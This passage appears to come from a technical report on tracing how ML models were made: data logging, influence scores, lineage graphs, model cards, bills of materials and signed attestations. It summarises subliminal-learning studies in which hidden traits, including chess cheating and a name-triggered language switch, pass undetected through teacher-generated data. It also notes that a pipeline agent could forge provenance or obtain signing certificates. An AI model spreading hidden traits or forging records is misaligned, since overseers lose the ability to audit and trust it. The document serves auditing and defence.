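Chen and colleagues measured the cost on one set of small photographs and two sets of brain scans:

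| Dataset | Examples | Seconds per pass, without and with FG-Trac | Log size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 9.31 and 9.47 | 1,199 MB |
| ABIDE (brain scans) | 871 | 0.53 and 1.31 | 1,072 MB |
| ADHD-200 (brain scans) | 582 | 0.28 and 0.83 | 479 MB |

Accuracy hardly changed. The CIFAR-10 log is more than six times the size of the photographs, which take up about 184 MB uncompressed, but it covers 100 passes and uses only about 200 bytes per photograph per pass. At that rate, logging all 64,000 uses of an example in candidate 17's training would take about 13 MB.

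The influence scores would take far more computation. Each score needs the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) for a single example, and computing that for every example at one checkpoint takes about as much work as another training pass. With five checkpoints, candidate 17 would need the equivalent of seven passes instead of two. Chen and colleagues tested only small networks on one modest GPU, so the overhead for a language model is unknown.

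FG-Trac hashes the person's ID, not the data, so an auditor couldn't tell from the hashed ID whether an engineer had rewritten a customer's conversation before training. A record should include a hash of the content as well as the hashed ID. Chen and colleagues assume that the operator doesn't switch off the logging or suppress entries before the system publishes the hash.

### From use to effect

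Suppose the logs show that candidate 17 was trained on an outdated refund rule eight times. The rule may have caused the bad advice, or the same mistake may have come from the chats or the base model.

One approach is to search the training data for text that resembles the model's output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to computer code. A small neural network picks the 100 most similar snippets from a database, and an older plagiarism-detection method then ranks them. On fragments of 60 tokens or more, with some variable names changed, the combination beat the older method alone by up to 5.4%. However, the test fragments came from the database itself, so each had a correct match, which real model output may not have. Gurioli and colleagues note that a match does not prove the model memorised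 the snippet, and that the search needs access to the training data.

The influence scores in FG-Trac come from a method called TracInCP, which uses gradients instead of similar wording. Training on example *a* changes the weights by −η∇ℓ(*a*), where ℓ is the error on one example and η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the error on another example *b* then changes by −η∇ℓ(*b*)·∇ℓ(*a*). If the product of the two gradients is positive, training on *a* reduced the error on *b*. FG-Trac adds up these products over the saved checkpoints:

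influence of *a* on *b* = Σ<sub>c</sub> ∇ℓ(*w*<sub>c</sub>, *b*)·∇ℓ(*w*<sub>c</sub>, *a*)

Here *w*<sub>c</sub> stands for the weights at checkpoint *c*. The formula leaves out the learning rate η, so a late checkpoint counts as much as an early one, even though the learning rate is often very small by then.

The scores look sensible on photographs. A picture of a deer scored about 9 to 12 for its effect on other deer pictures, and about −1.6 for pictures of frogs, cats and horses. This only checks plausibility, since nobody retrained the model without the deer picture. The ADHD participant had a positive influence on 22 other people's results, a negative influence on 36 and a net score of 7,486.968. The net score has no natural unit, and it doesn't establish whether any diagnosis would have been different without that person's scan.

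Retraining is a more direct test. An auditor could retrain candidate 17 without the policy questions for no more than $30 a run, and repeat the run with several seeds because even identical runs differ slightly. Retraining once for each of the mix's 20,000 distinct examples, with that example removed, would cost up to $600,000. It could still miss the cause if two examples contained the same wrong rule, because removing either one would leave the other.

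Repeatedly halving the data is cheaper. The auditor removes half of the policy questions, retrains the model, checks whether the bad advice disappears, and continues with whichever half contains the cause. Twelve rounds would narrow 4,000 questions to one and cost about $360. This works only if a single question is responsible and its effect is larger than the ordinary variation between training runs.

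## Recording parent models, teachers and merges

If candidate 17 still gives bad advice after the auditor has removed every suspect example and retrained it, the problem may come from another model. Candidate 17's record lists one parent, base model B. Many models have several parents, and the lineage graph needs an edge for each.

### Five ways to make one model from another

| Method | Edges the graph needs | What an auditor loses without them |
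|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | From the parent's weights to the new model | The link to flaws and data inherited from the parent |
| Adapter | From the exact base model and the adapter to the combined model | The ability to rebuild the model that customers used |
| Merging | From every source model, with its share and the merging method | The link to flaws and data from the unlisted sources |
| Quantization | From the original model to the compressed copy, with the tool and settings | The link between the model that passed the tests and the one in use |
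| Distillation | From the teacher to the data it wrote, or to the run in which it scored the student | Often the only evidence of the teacher's involvement |

A fine-tuned model keeps much of what its parent learned, including weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites a finding that attack prompts developed against a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models. If someone published such an attack on B, the company could follow the edges from B and see that all 40 candidates might be vulnerable.

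An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the base model's weights stay fixed. In LoRA, a common type, each large matrix *W* becomes *W* + (α/*r*)*PQ*. *P* and *Q* are thin matrices, *r* (the rank) is the width they share, and α sets the strength of the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Developers often store the adapter as a separate file. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that loading it onto a different version of the base model gives undefined behaviour, so the record needs the base model's hash as well as its name.

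Merging combines the weights of several models without further training. A pipeline could multiply candidate 17's weights by 0.6 and candidate 31's by 0.4, then add the results. An experiment tracker may not record the merge, because no training job runs, yet the merged model depends on both candidates' training data.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. The rounding changes the file's hash and can change some of the model's answers, but people often keep the original name for the copy, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out. If the pipeline tested candidate 17 at 16 bits and customers got a 4-bit copy, the test scores are for a different file from the one customers have.

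In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs and need not copy any of its weights. Researchers can often infer a model's parent by comparing weights, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) excludes distillation from its comparison tool because this method cannot detect it. A distilled model's record therefore has to include the teacher's name.

### Subliminal learning

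The teacher's identity matters even when someone has checked the data it wrote, as Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher model to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every answer that wasn't a properly formatted list and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The student (GPT-4.1 nano) named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

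The effect seemed to require that teacher and student share a base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher did not pass the preference on to a Qwen student, for instance. A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' explanation shows why. Both models start from weights *w*, and the teacher's training adds a small change *d*. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* lists how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η is the learning rate. The product of this change with *d* is

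*d* · η*J*ᵀ*Jd* = η‖*Jd*‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore tends to move towards the teacher in all respects, including its love of owls, even if the prompts are only about numbers. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the main result using 10,000 number sequences per trait. In one case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. Ministral showed almost no effect. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers produced by a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing,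 so an auditor who inspected the numbers would probably have found nothing.

More worrying traits can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game and trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, whose training data contained neither names nor French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In both cases the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone.

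Later work suggests that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), however, a Llama student was trained on a million sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The student then named cats in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student. These figures come from one run per setting.

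In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, the training data and its order, the model size and the architecture, and found some transfer in every condition. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students with the same base as their teacher ended up with a stronger preference than any control student. With different starting weights and data order, 19% did. The median increase among these students was 35.3 percentage points with the same base and 0.8 points with a different one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training for so long that it damaged the student's language ability, which a normal pipeline would be set up to avoid.

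The effect also depends on training settings. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it peaked at certain adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The title overstates the result, since Tang and colleagues got transfer while training all the weights. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, and in 12.9% with an empty one. An auditor who tested it without that prompt could easily miss the preference.

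### What to record about a teacher

If a model wrote the 4,000 policy questions in data mix 17, the manifest should name that teacher model, even if a person has read every question and found nothing wrong. It should also name the teacher's base model, because a teacher descended from B is much more likely to pass on hidden traits to candidate 17.

The record needs the teacher's system prompt and sampling settings as well as a hash of its weights. In the owl experiment, the teacher was the original model with a different system prompt, so its hash would be the same as that of a teacher with no special preference for owls.

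In on-policy distillation, which Tang and colleagues also tested, the student generates the training text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. A manifest of text files would contain nothing from the teacher, so the graph needs a direct edge from the teacher to the training run.

Naming the teacher gives the auditor a possible cause to test, though it doesn't prove that the teacher caused the bad advice. The auditor could use plain B to generate answers to the same questions, retrain candidate 17 on those answers, and compare the two models. The subliminal learning studies used the same kind of control, which would cost at most $30 a run here.

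### Tracing a model back through its ancestors

Cesarano and Monperrus call a model traceable if someone can list and verify all its ancestors and descendants. They argue that this is harder for AI models than for compiled software, partly because training isn't exactly repeatable. Merged and distilled models have several parents, which often come from different organisations. The lineage graph also has to include policy decisions, such as the safety threshold that candidate 17 passed.

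in-toto and SLSA are two common frameworks for signed statements about how software was built. A developer could enter both sources of a merge in SLSA's list of dependencies, so Cesarano and Monperrus somewhat overstate the problem when they say the frameworks can represent only repeatable steps with a single parent. However, the list has no standard field for each source's share, and SLSA doesn't require anyone to check how the dependencies were made. Signing the last step of a merge would therefore leave most of the merged model's ancestry unverified.

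In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) tried to trace the ancestry of four well-documented model releases. Their system, ModSleuth, uses AI agents to read papers, code and model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with their models), and repeats the search for every ancestor it finds. Some chains of ancestors were eight steps long. Of the links that a second language model verified, 350 were operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it, and only 28 were cases of one model inheriting another's weights, so a graph of parent models alone would miss most of this influence. For each release, 75% to 82% of the links led to another organisation's models or data.

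One of the releases, SmolLM3, was trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. A classifier trained on ratings by Llama-3-70B-Instruct chose the pages, but SmolLM3's card doesn't mention Llama. Candidate 17 has a similar ancestor, quality model Q, which selected its support chats, so Q needs its own lineage record.

In several cases, ModSleuth found links that even the original developers didn't know about. The system relies on public documents, so the true number of links is probably higher than it found. Organisations also have reasons not to publish these links. Cesarano and Monperrus mention data licences, trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits, and suggest signed claims that confirm a particular property without revealing the details.

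### LAION-5B and orders to delete models

An auditor who finds a bad dataset has to trace the graph forwards to every model made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images, included 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material. Developers had used the dataset to train Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing affected models where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that nobody could automate this, because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

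Models descended from LAION-5B were hard to trace, partly because the dataset contained links to images rather than the images themselves, so each developer downloaded a separate copy. A developer could train a model on that copy and publish it without mentioning the dataset. Someone else could then fine-tune that model without naming it as the parent, or train a third model on images the first had generated. Finding all the descendants would have required a record from every developer along the way.

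A few missing parent links can hide a large part of a model family. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. Only two of Granite's 18 direct children had descendants. If the developers of those two had not recorded Granite as the parent, a search from IBM's model would have missed both and the 128 models below them.

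The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made this kind of search a legal duty for some companies by ordering them to delete models as well as the data behind them. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos and videos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. A 2023 order required Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, to delete images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed with them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

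If such an order covered the support chats, the company would have to find every candidate trained on them, along with each candidate's checkpoints, adapters, merges and quantized copies. Without a lineage graph, it would have to choose between deleting everything and risking a breach of the order. A student model trained on candidate 17's answers would be a harder case, because it learned from the chats only indirectly.

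### How many public models name a parent

Hugging Face lets developers name a model's parent in a field called "base_model". The field is optional, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that nobody verifies it. Laufer and colleagues used these entries to map fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies. The tags have no category for a teacher model, so a developer could fill in everything and still leave the teacher out.

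*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of the site's more than 1.5 million models had a declared parent. An empty parent field doesn't always mean a missing record, because developers trained some of these models from scratch.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports that, in a sample of over 800,000 models, about 36% had no model card and about 60% had either no card or one with no useful information about the original model. This may explain why Horwitz and colleagues state that over 60% of models have no documentation at all, a doubtful figure given that Laufer and colleagues found model cards for 67%. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Horwitz and colleagues but misreport the figure as the share of models with no documented parent.

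A parent's name is also less useful if nobody recorded how the new model was made from it. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half lacked this information. They trained a program to predict the method from each model's configuration file and tags. The predictions increased the number of chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788.

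Researchers know less about how often a declared parent is wrong. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports that the card text of 2,055 derived models, excluding the base_model field, mentioned the correct base model in only 54.3% of cases. The 2024 study estimated, from 500 cards checked by hand, that fewer than half of the informative ones named the direct parent. Many named the original base model instead, which leaves out any data that developers added in between. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a finding that 96% of 1.82 million models had at least one critical field missing or incorrect, but that figure isn't limited to parentage.

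Some false lineage claims are more serious than a skipped generation. Bin Adil and Aamir describe Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. An automated pipeline can at least avoid mistakes about its models' direct parents by hashing every model file it loads and recording it as a parent before training starts. But if a parent came from Hugging Face with an empty base_model field, the pipeline cannot fill in that parent's ancestors from its page.

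## Model cards and bills of materials

A model card is a short text about what a model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it fails. For many models, it is the only account outsiders see of how the model was made. Model pages on Hugging Face are model cards, and they often omit the model's parent. A bill of materials gives some of the same information in machine-readable form, listing the model's components, such as its parent and datasets. If a dataset turns out to be bad, a company that uses a thousand outside models can run a program to search their bills of materials for it instead of reading every card. Ideally, developers produce both documents from the lineage record.

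### What goes on a model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* because people who adopted a trained model had little way of knowing where it would fail. For example, researchers found that commercial face recognition systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women only after the systems were in use. A card is one or two pages long and has nine sections. One example covers the first and fifth versions of a program that detects abusive comments. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so each release needs its own card.

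Lineage is a small part of the model card format. Mitchell and colleagues ask for less detail about training data than about test data, because training data may be proprietary, and they don't ask for a parent model. Their sample card for a smile detector mentions earlier training on face recognition but doesn't identify the resulting model. Hugging Face's base_model field identifies the parent model when developers fill it in.

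Candidate 17's card could look like this, with invented values:

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Language model from the company's model team, fine-tuned from base model B |
| Intended use | Answering customers' questions about orders and refunds; not for legal advice |
| Factors (conditions that may affect results) | Length of the conversation; type of question |
| Metrics | Accuracy on support questions; share of harmful requests refused |
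| Evaluation data | Support test set, version 3 |
| Training data | Customer conversations and questions about company policy |
| Quantitative analyses | 71% accuracy; 96% of harmful requests refused |
| Ethical considerations | Training conversations may contain personal details |
| Caveats and recommendations | Answers may be out of date after a policy change |

A customer could learn something from this card, but an auditor would find most of the five questions unanswered. The card doesn't mention that the pipeline trained on each policy question eight times, that quality model Q filtered the conversations, or that there were 39 other candidates. It has no hashes either, so an auditor couldn't tell whether it describes the weights customers are using.

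### SPDX and CycloneDX

Software companies use bills of materials to find which of their products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. Two widely used formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP, now cover AI models. According to the documentation of SBoM, a software library for CycloneDX, the format can hold a whole model card in a structure adapted from a TensorFlow toolkit.

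The main facts about candidate 17 would go into these fields:

| Fact | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 17, hash a4d2 | Component of type "machine-learning-model" | "AIPackage" |
| Parent: base model B, hash 5e1a | Entry under "ancestors", in the "pedigree" section | "descendantOf" link to B's entry |
| Data mix 17, hash c07d | Entry under "datasets" that points to a data component | "trainedOn" link to a dataset package |
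| Learning rate 0.00001, 2 passes | Named properties | "hyperparameter" entries |
| 71% accuracy | "performanceMetrics", with room for a confidence interval | "metric" entries |
| Out-of-date answers after a policy change | "technicalLimitations" | "limitation" |
| How the pipeline trained the model | "formulation", a description of the production steps | "informationAboutTraining" |

In an example from CycloneDX, a text-to-speech model has one ancestor, "base-phoneme-model", version 0.9.0. The entry links to the ancestor's own bill of materials, so a program could trace earlier generations. But the example has no hash for the ancestor, and it gives the training dataset's version as "SNAPSHOT", which would not help with a file like the support chats.

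CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, has better examples. It identifies the language model Qwen-7B by an address that includes the full commit hash of its repository, and it treats each quantized copy of a model as a separate component. It also notes that a model's version on Hugging Face may be a branch, which is less precise than a commit.

Both formats can list several ancestors, so they can name the sources of a merge. Neither has a dedicated field for each source's share or for a teacher model. A developer could enter the teacher as an ancestor, but a program could not then distinguish it from a parent whose weights the model inherited.

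SPDX groups its fields into profiles. The Build profile covers start and end times, settings and the hash of the configuration file, and the Dataset profile covers the data. In the AI profile, *hyperparameter* entries are pairs of names and values, so a program can find every model with a learning rate above 0.0001. The *informationAboutTraining* field is much harder to search reliably because it describes the data, algorithms and techniques in a single block of free text.

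Most of this information is optional. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* requires no entries for hyperparameters, training information or limitations. SPDX's *AI* has only two conformance rules, and both concern licences. Candidate 17's file could therefore conform to the profile without mentioning B or data mix 17. Even a full file would have no standard place for the 39 discarded candidates or the rule that chose among them. The company could add custom fields, but other people's software wouldn't be able to interpret them.

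### How complete these documents are

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzes about 32,000 Hugging Face model cards. Their quality varied widely, and developers often left the sections on evaluation and limitations empty or incomplete. The study found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, so developers have some incentive to write them.

Large companies' disclosures have got worse by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about their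 models, such as size and architecture (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

Part of the fall since 2024 comes from stricter indicators and a different set of companies. Some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The Index measures only what companies publish, so a company with a low score may still have excellent internal records.

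In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran OWASP's bill-of-materials generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator fills in a CycloneDX file from a model's public page and scores it out of 100. The average score was 54 and the highest was 69. The average overstates how complete the files are, because 20 points are for four fields, such as a serial number, that every file contained. The model-card fields were worth 30 points, and the average file earned fewer than six of them.

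| Information | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Hyperparameters | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Almost every file had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text. The figure for datasets is far above the 7.1% reported for Hugging Face as a whole, perhaps because developers document popular models better.

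The generator may have caused some of the gaps. It found no intended use, performance metrics or training information for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) studied 48 long, popular cards, and all of them described the model's intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear, so their figures measure what the tool could extract, which may be less than developers wrote.

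### Automatically generated cards

A program could copy much of candidate 17's documentation straight from the experiment tracker. Hashes, dates, hyperparameters, software versions and scores need no interpretation, although they are only as accurate as the tracker's entries. Choosing which scores to publish takes some judgement. Describing intended use, ethical risks and limitations takes much more, because a tracker doesn't measure what a model is suitable for. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a commercial product that works roughly this way. The product collects metadata from sources such as training logs, lets authorised users edit certain fields, and exports the result as CycloneDX or SPDX.

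The main tests of AI-written cards used research papers and published files instead of tracker data. Toma and colleagues had a language model write new cards for their 48 models. Two other language models then checked each section against the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements. The checkers found no errors in 26 of the cards (54%) and marked one to three of the 34 sections as incorrect in each of the other 22. Toma and colleagues sorted these errors by type but didn't confirm that each one was real.

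About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as wrong dataset sizes and hyperparameters. Copying these values from a tracker, without using a language model, would avoid many of these mistakes. Another 23% were unsupported guesses, such as a model's language specialisation inferred from its name.

The AI-written cards also omitted some important information more often. Seventeen of them lacked the training datasets and 12 lacked the caveats, compared with 3 of the original cards in each case. The 54% figure doesn't reflect these omissions, because the language models judged accuracy, not completeness.

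Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *MetaGAI*, with 2,541 entries on models and datasets. They had ten language models write cards from a research paper and compared these with reference cards. A group of language models, including two of the ten, had compiled the reference cards from the paper, the code and the Hugging Face page. The best model filled in 79% of the fields in the reference model cards. Also giving it the code and the Hugging Face page barely improved its cards. On average, the ten models filled in more than 70% of explicit fields such as model details and performance, but less than half of those on ethical considerations and maintenance. Newer models would probably omit less, but they couldn't supply undocumented facts.

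### Drift and omission

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". Even an honest card can become wrong when the model changes. For example, the paper on OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper describes an input with 80 frequency channels, but the configuration file for the later large-v3 version specifies 128. In Toma and colleagues' test, the AI-written card for large-v3 listed 80. Cards for quantized copies can be wrong in a similar way, because they often reuse text from the original model's card.

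A card can also mislead by omission. For example, it could accurately report candidate 17's 71% from the lenient scoring program but leave out its 66% from the strict one. Real companies leave out similar information. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 developers adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

Documents can also be lost when a model passes from one organization to another. *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a GitHub proposal by ralphbean, describes how a company that copies a model into its own registry may keep all, some or none of the signed documents that came with it.

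Developers could make cards easier to check by linking each statement to a hashed record. Candidate 17's card would give, next to the 71%, the hash of the score file, which lists weights a4d2, test set version 3 and evaluation commit 41ab. An auditor could confirm that the file matches its hash, compare its score with the card's, and then read the scoring program to see how lenient it was.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes automating part of this check. Developers would sign statements about a model's data, code and settings, and tie them to the hash of its weights. They would put the scan results, test summaries and deployment requirements in a CycloneDX file. Before anyone could use the model in a trusted environment, a program would check the evidence and admit, quarantine or block the model. The paper presents a design and a plan for testing it,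 but no results yet.

Links like these should work well for detecting drift. If the company retrained or quantized candidate 17, the new weights would no longer match the hash on the card. The links help less with judgements, because no single file can establish that a model is suitable for customer support.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because a missing statement has no link to follow. A fixed template makes blank sections visible, but placeholder text can hide them, as it did in almost all the description fields in Erfan and colleagues' sample. To find out what candidate 17's card leaves out, the auditor needs the lineage record, which the company may not want to share. If the card includes a hash of the whole record, the auditor can at least check that any record the company later shares is the one it had when it published the card.

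## Signed statements about how a model was made

A hash on candidate 17's card identifies one exact record, but anyone can compute a hash, so a stranger could copy the card and replace both the record and its hash. A customer would still see that the two match. To rule this out, the company can issue an attestation, which is a signed, machine-readable statement about how an artifact was made. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists three kinds of claim that a developer can sign. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim also gives the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim gives some other fact about the model, such as a test score.

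### An attestation for candidate 17

A provenance claim for candidate 17 could look like this, with the invented values from its run record:

| Part | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Subject | Weights 17, SHA-256 hash a4d2 |
| Statement | Type of claim | SLSA build provenance, version 1 |
| Claim | Kind of job | Fine-tuning |
| Claim | Settings | Learning rate 0.00001, 64 examples per step, 2 passes, seed 1717 |
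| Claim | Inputs | Base model B (5e1a), data mix 17 (c07d), code at commit 9f3c with patch 88b1, container image (3b9f) |
| Claim | Builder | The company's training platform |
| Claim | Run | Run 17, Saturday 02:10 to 04:45 |
| Envelope | Signature | Made with the training platform's private key |

The layout follows in-toto's *Attestation Spec*, which calls the claim a "predicate" and keeps it separate from the statement and the envelope. A program can therefore check the signature without interpreting the claim, and a company can define its own type of claim, such as one for selection history.

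Suppose an online shop wants to run candidate 17 on its own computers. Before loading the model, its software should:

1. verify the signature on the statement with the public key;
2. confirm that the key belongs to the company's training platform;
3. hash the weights file on disk and compare the result with a4d2;
4. compare the claim with the shop's own rules, such as a list of base models it accepts.

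CoSAI recommends checking right after the download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory, which would catch any change to the file in between. The check catches some substitutions and misses others:

| Substitution | Result |
|---|---|
| Candidate 22's weights under candidate 17's name | Fails, because the file's hash isn't a4d2 |
| Candidate 31's genuine attestation next to candidate 17's weights | Fails, because the attestation has a different subject |
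| A different data mix in the signed statement | Fails, because the signature no longer matches |
| A new statement signed with an attacker's key | Fails only if the shop checks whose key it is |
| An older, faulty candidate with its own genuine attestation | Passes, unless the shop's rules exclude that candidate |
| A false claim signed by the training platform | Passes |

An attacker could also delete an attestation. If the company signed the model's files separately, that signature would still verify without the provenance claim. In the GitHub proposal *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean explains that this is deliberate. People add attestations such as security scans long after a model's release, and each addition would break the signature on the files if it also covered a shared file of attestations. ralphbean instead proposes that recipients require particular attestations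 from particular signers. This works for provenance, which the shop can demand from every supplier, but it doesn't help if an attacker deletes an unfavourable test report that the shop never knew existed.

### in-toto, SLSA, Sigstore and OpenSSF Model Signing

The in-toto format doesn't require anyone to protect the machine that writes the statement. SLSA (pronounced "salsa") fills this gap with levels of assurance for the build process. If fine-tuning counts as a build, the levels would apply to candidate 17 as follows:

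| Build level | Requirement | Effect for candidate 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No assurance |
| 1 | Provenance exists, signed or unsigned | The pipeline's agent could easily forge it |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Later edits break the signature, but the training script might be able to reach the signing key |
| 3 | The platform also isolates runs from each other and keeps the key away from user-defined steps | The script can't sign in the platform's name without exploiting a flaw in the platform |

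Level 3 matters a great deal for an automated pipeline, because an agent may have written the training script. But even at Level 3 the list of inputs may be incomplete, because SLSA only requires platforms to make a best effort to list a build's dependencies. If the script downloaded test questions halfway through the run, the platform could sign a statement that omitted them. An early draft of SLSA had a fourth level that required a complete list and banned undeclared inputs, and a future version may restore that level.

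Companies that train on their own GPUs also have to consider which machine generates the provenance. If the GPU machine does, SLSA applies the requirements to that machine, so a well-protected scheduler on another machine doesn't raise the run's SLSA level.

Sigstore connects signatures to identities. Companies traditionally keep one signing key for years, and a thief who copies it can sign as the company until somebody notices. With Sigstore, the training job presents a login token from a provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a certificate that links a key to the job's identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, and a public log keeps a copy of the certificate and signature. To verify a model, the recipient enters the identity and login provider they expect. Short-lived certificates make stolen keys much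 less useful, but an agent that has taken over the training job may be able to request a certificate in the job's name.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers all of a model's files with one signature. Besides weights, these usually include a configuration file and a tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. Someone could ruin the model's answers by replacing the tokenizer, without touching the weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, explains that the signer lists every file with its hash and signs the whole list. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change. Developers can sign through Sigstore, with an ordinary certificate or with a bare key.

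Large models take noticeable time to hash. At an assumed 2 gigabytes per second, hashing candidate 17's 8 gigabytes would take four seconds, and hashing a 131-gigabyte model would take over a minute. CoSAI therefore recommends hashing each file of a large model separately, so that a computer can process several files at once, and hashing each portion of a very large file separately.

### Current versions and users

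SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, added levels for source code, while levels for dependencies and the build environment are still in development (SLSA, 2025). Most SLSA users make ordinary software. In 2023, for instance, SLSA announced support in npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and in build tools for GitHub Actions. Both SLSA and OMS use the in-toto statement format, which is at version 1. The OMS software had reached *model-signing 1.1.1* by May 2026.

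NVIDIA was the first major model hub to sign its models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has worked with OpenSSF on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload.

NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it. CoSAI recommends signing a model after training and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but it doesn't record how Meta made them.

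Another weakness is that, under the verification instructions, users download NVIDIA's certificate from the same service that supplies the model. An attacker who took over that service might replace the model, signature and certificate together, but a customer who already had a copy of the real certificate would notice.

### Training claims and release claims

OMS identifies a model's files but leaves open what else a developer should sign. Tan and colleagues propose six claims about training and six about release:

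| Training claims | Release claims |
|---|---|
| Datasets, with versions or hashes and sampling rules | Name, version and hash |
| Scripts, configuration and commits | File format, including a ban on formats that can run code during loading |
| Libraries and container image | Whether the package contains custom code |
| Hyperparameters and random seeds, hashed | Results of malware and package scans |
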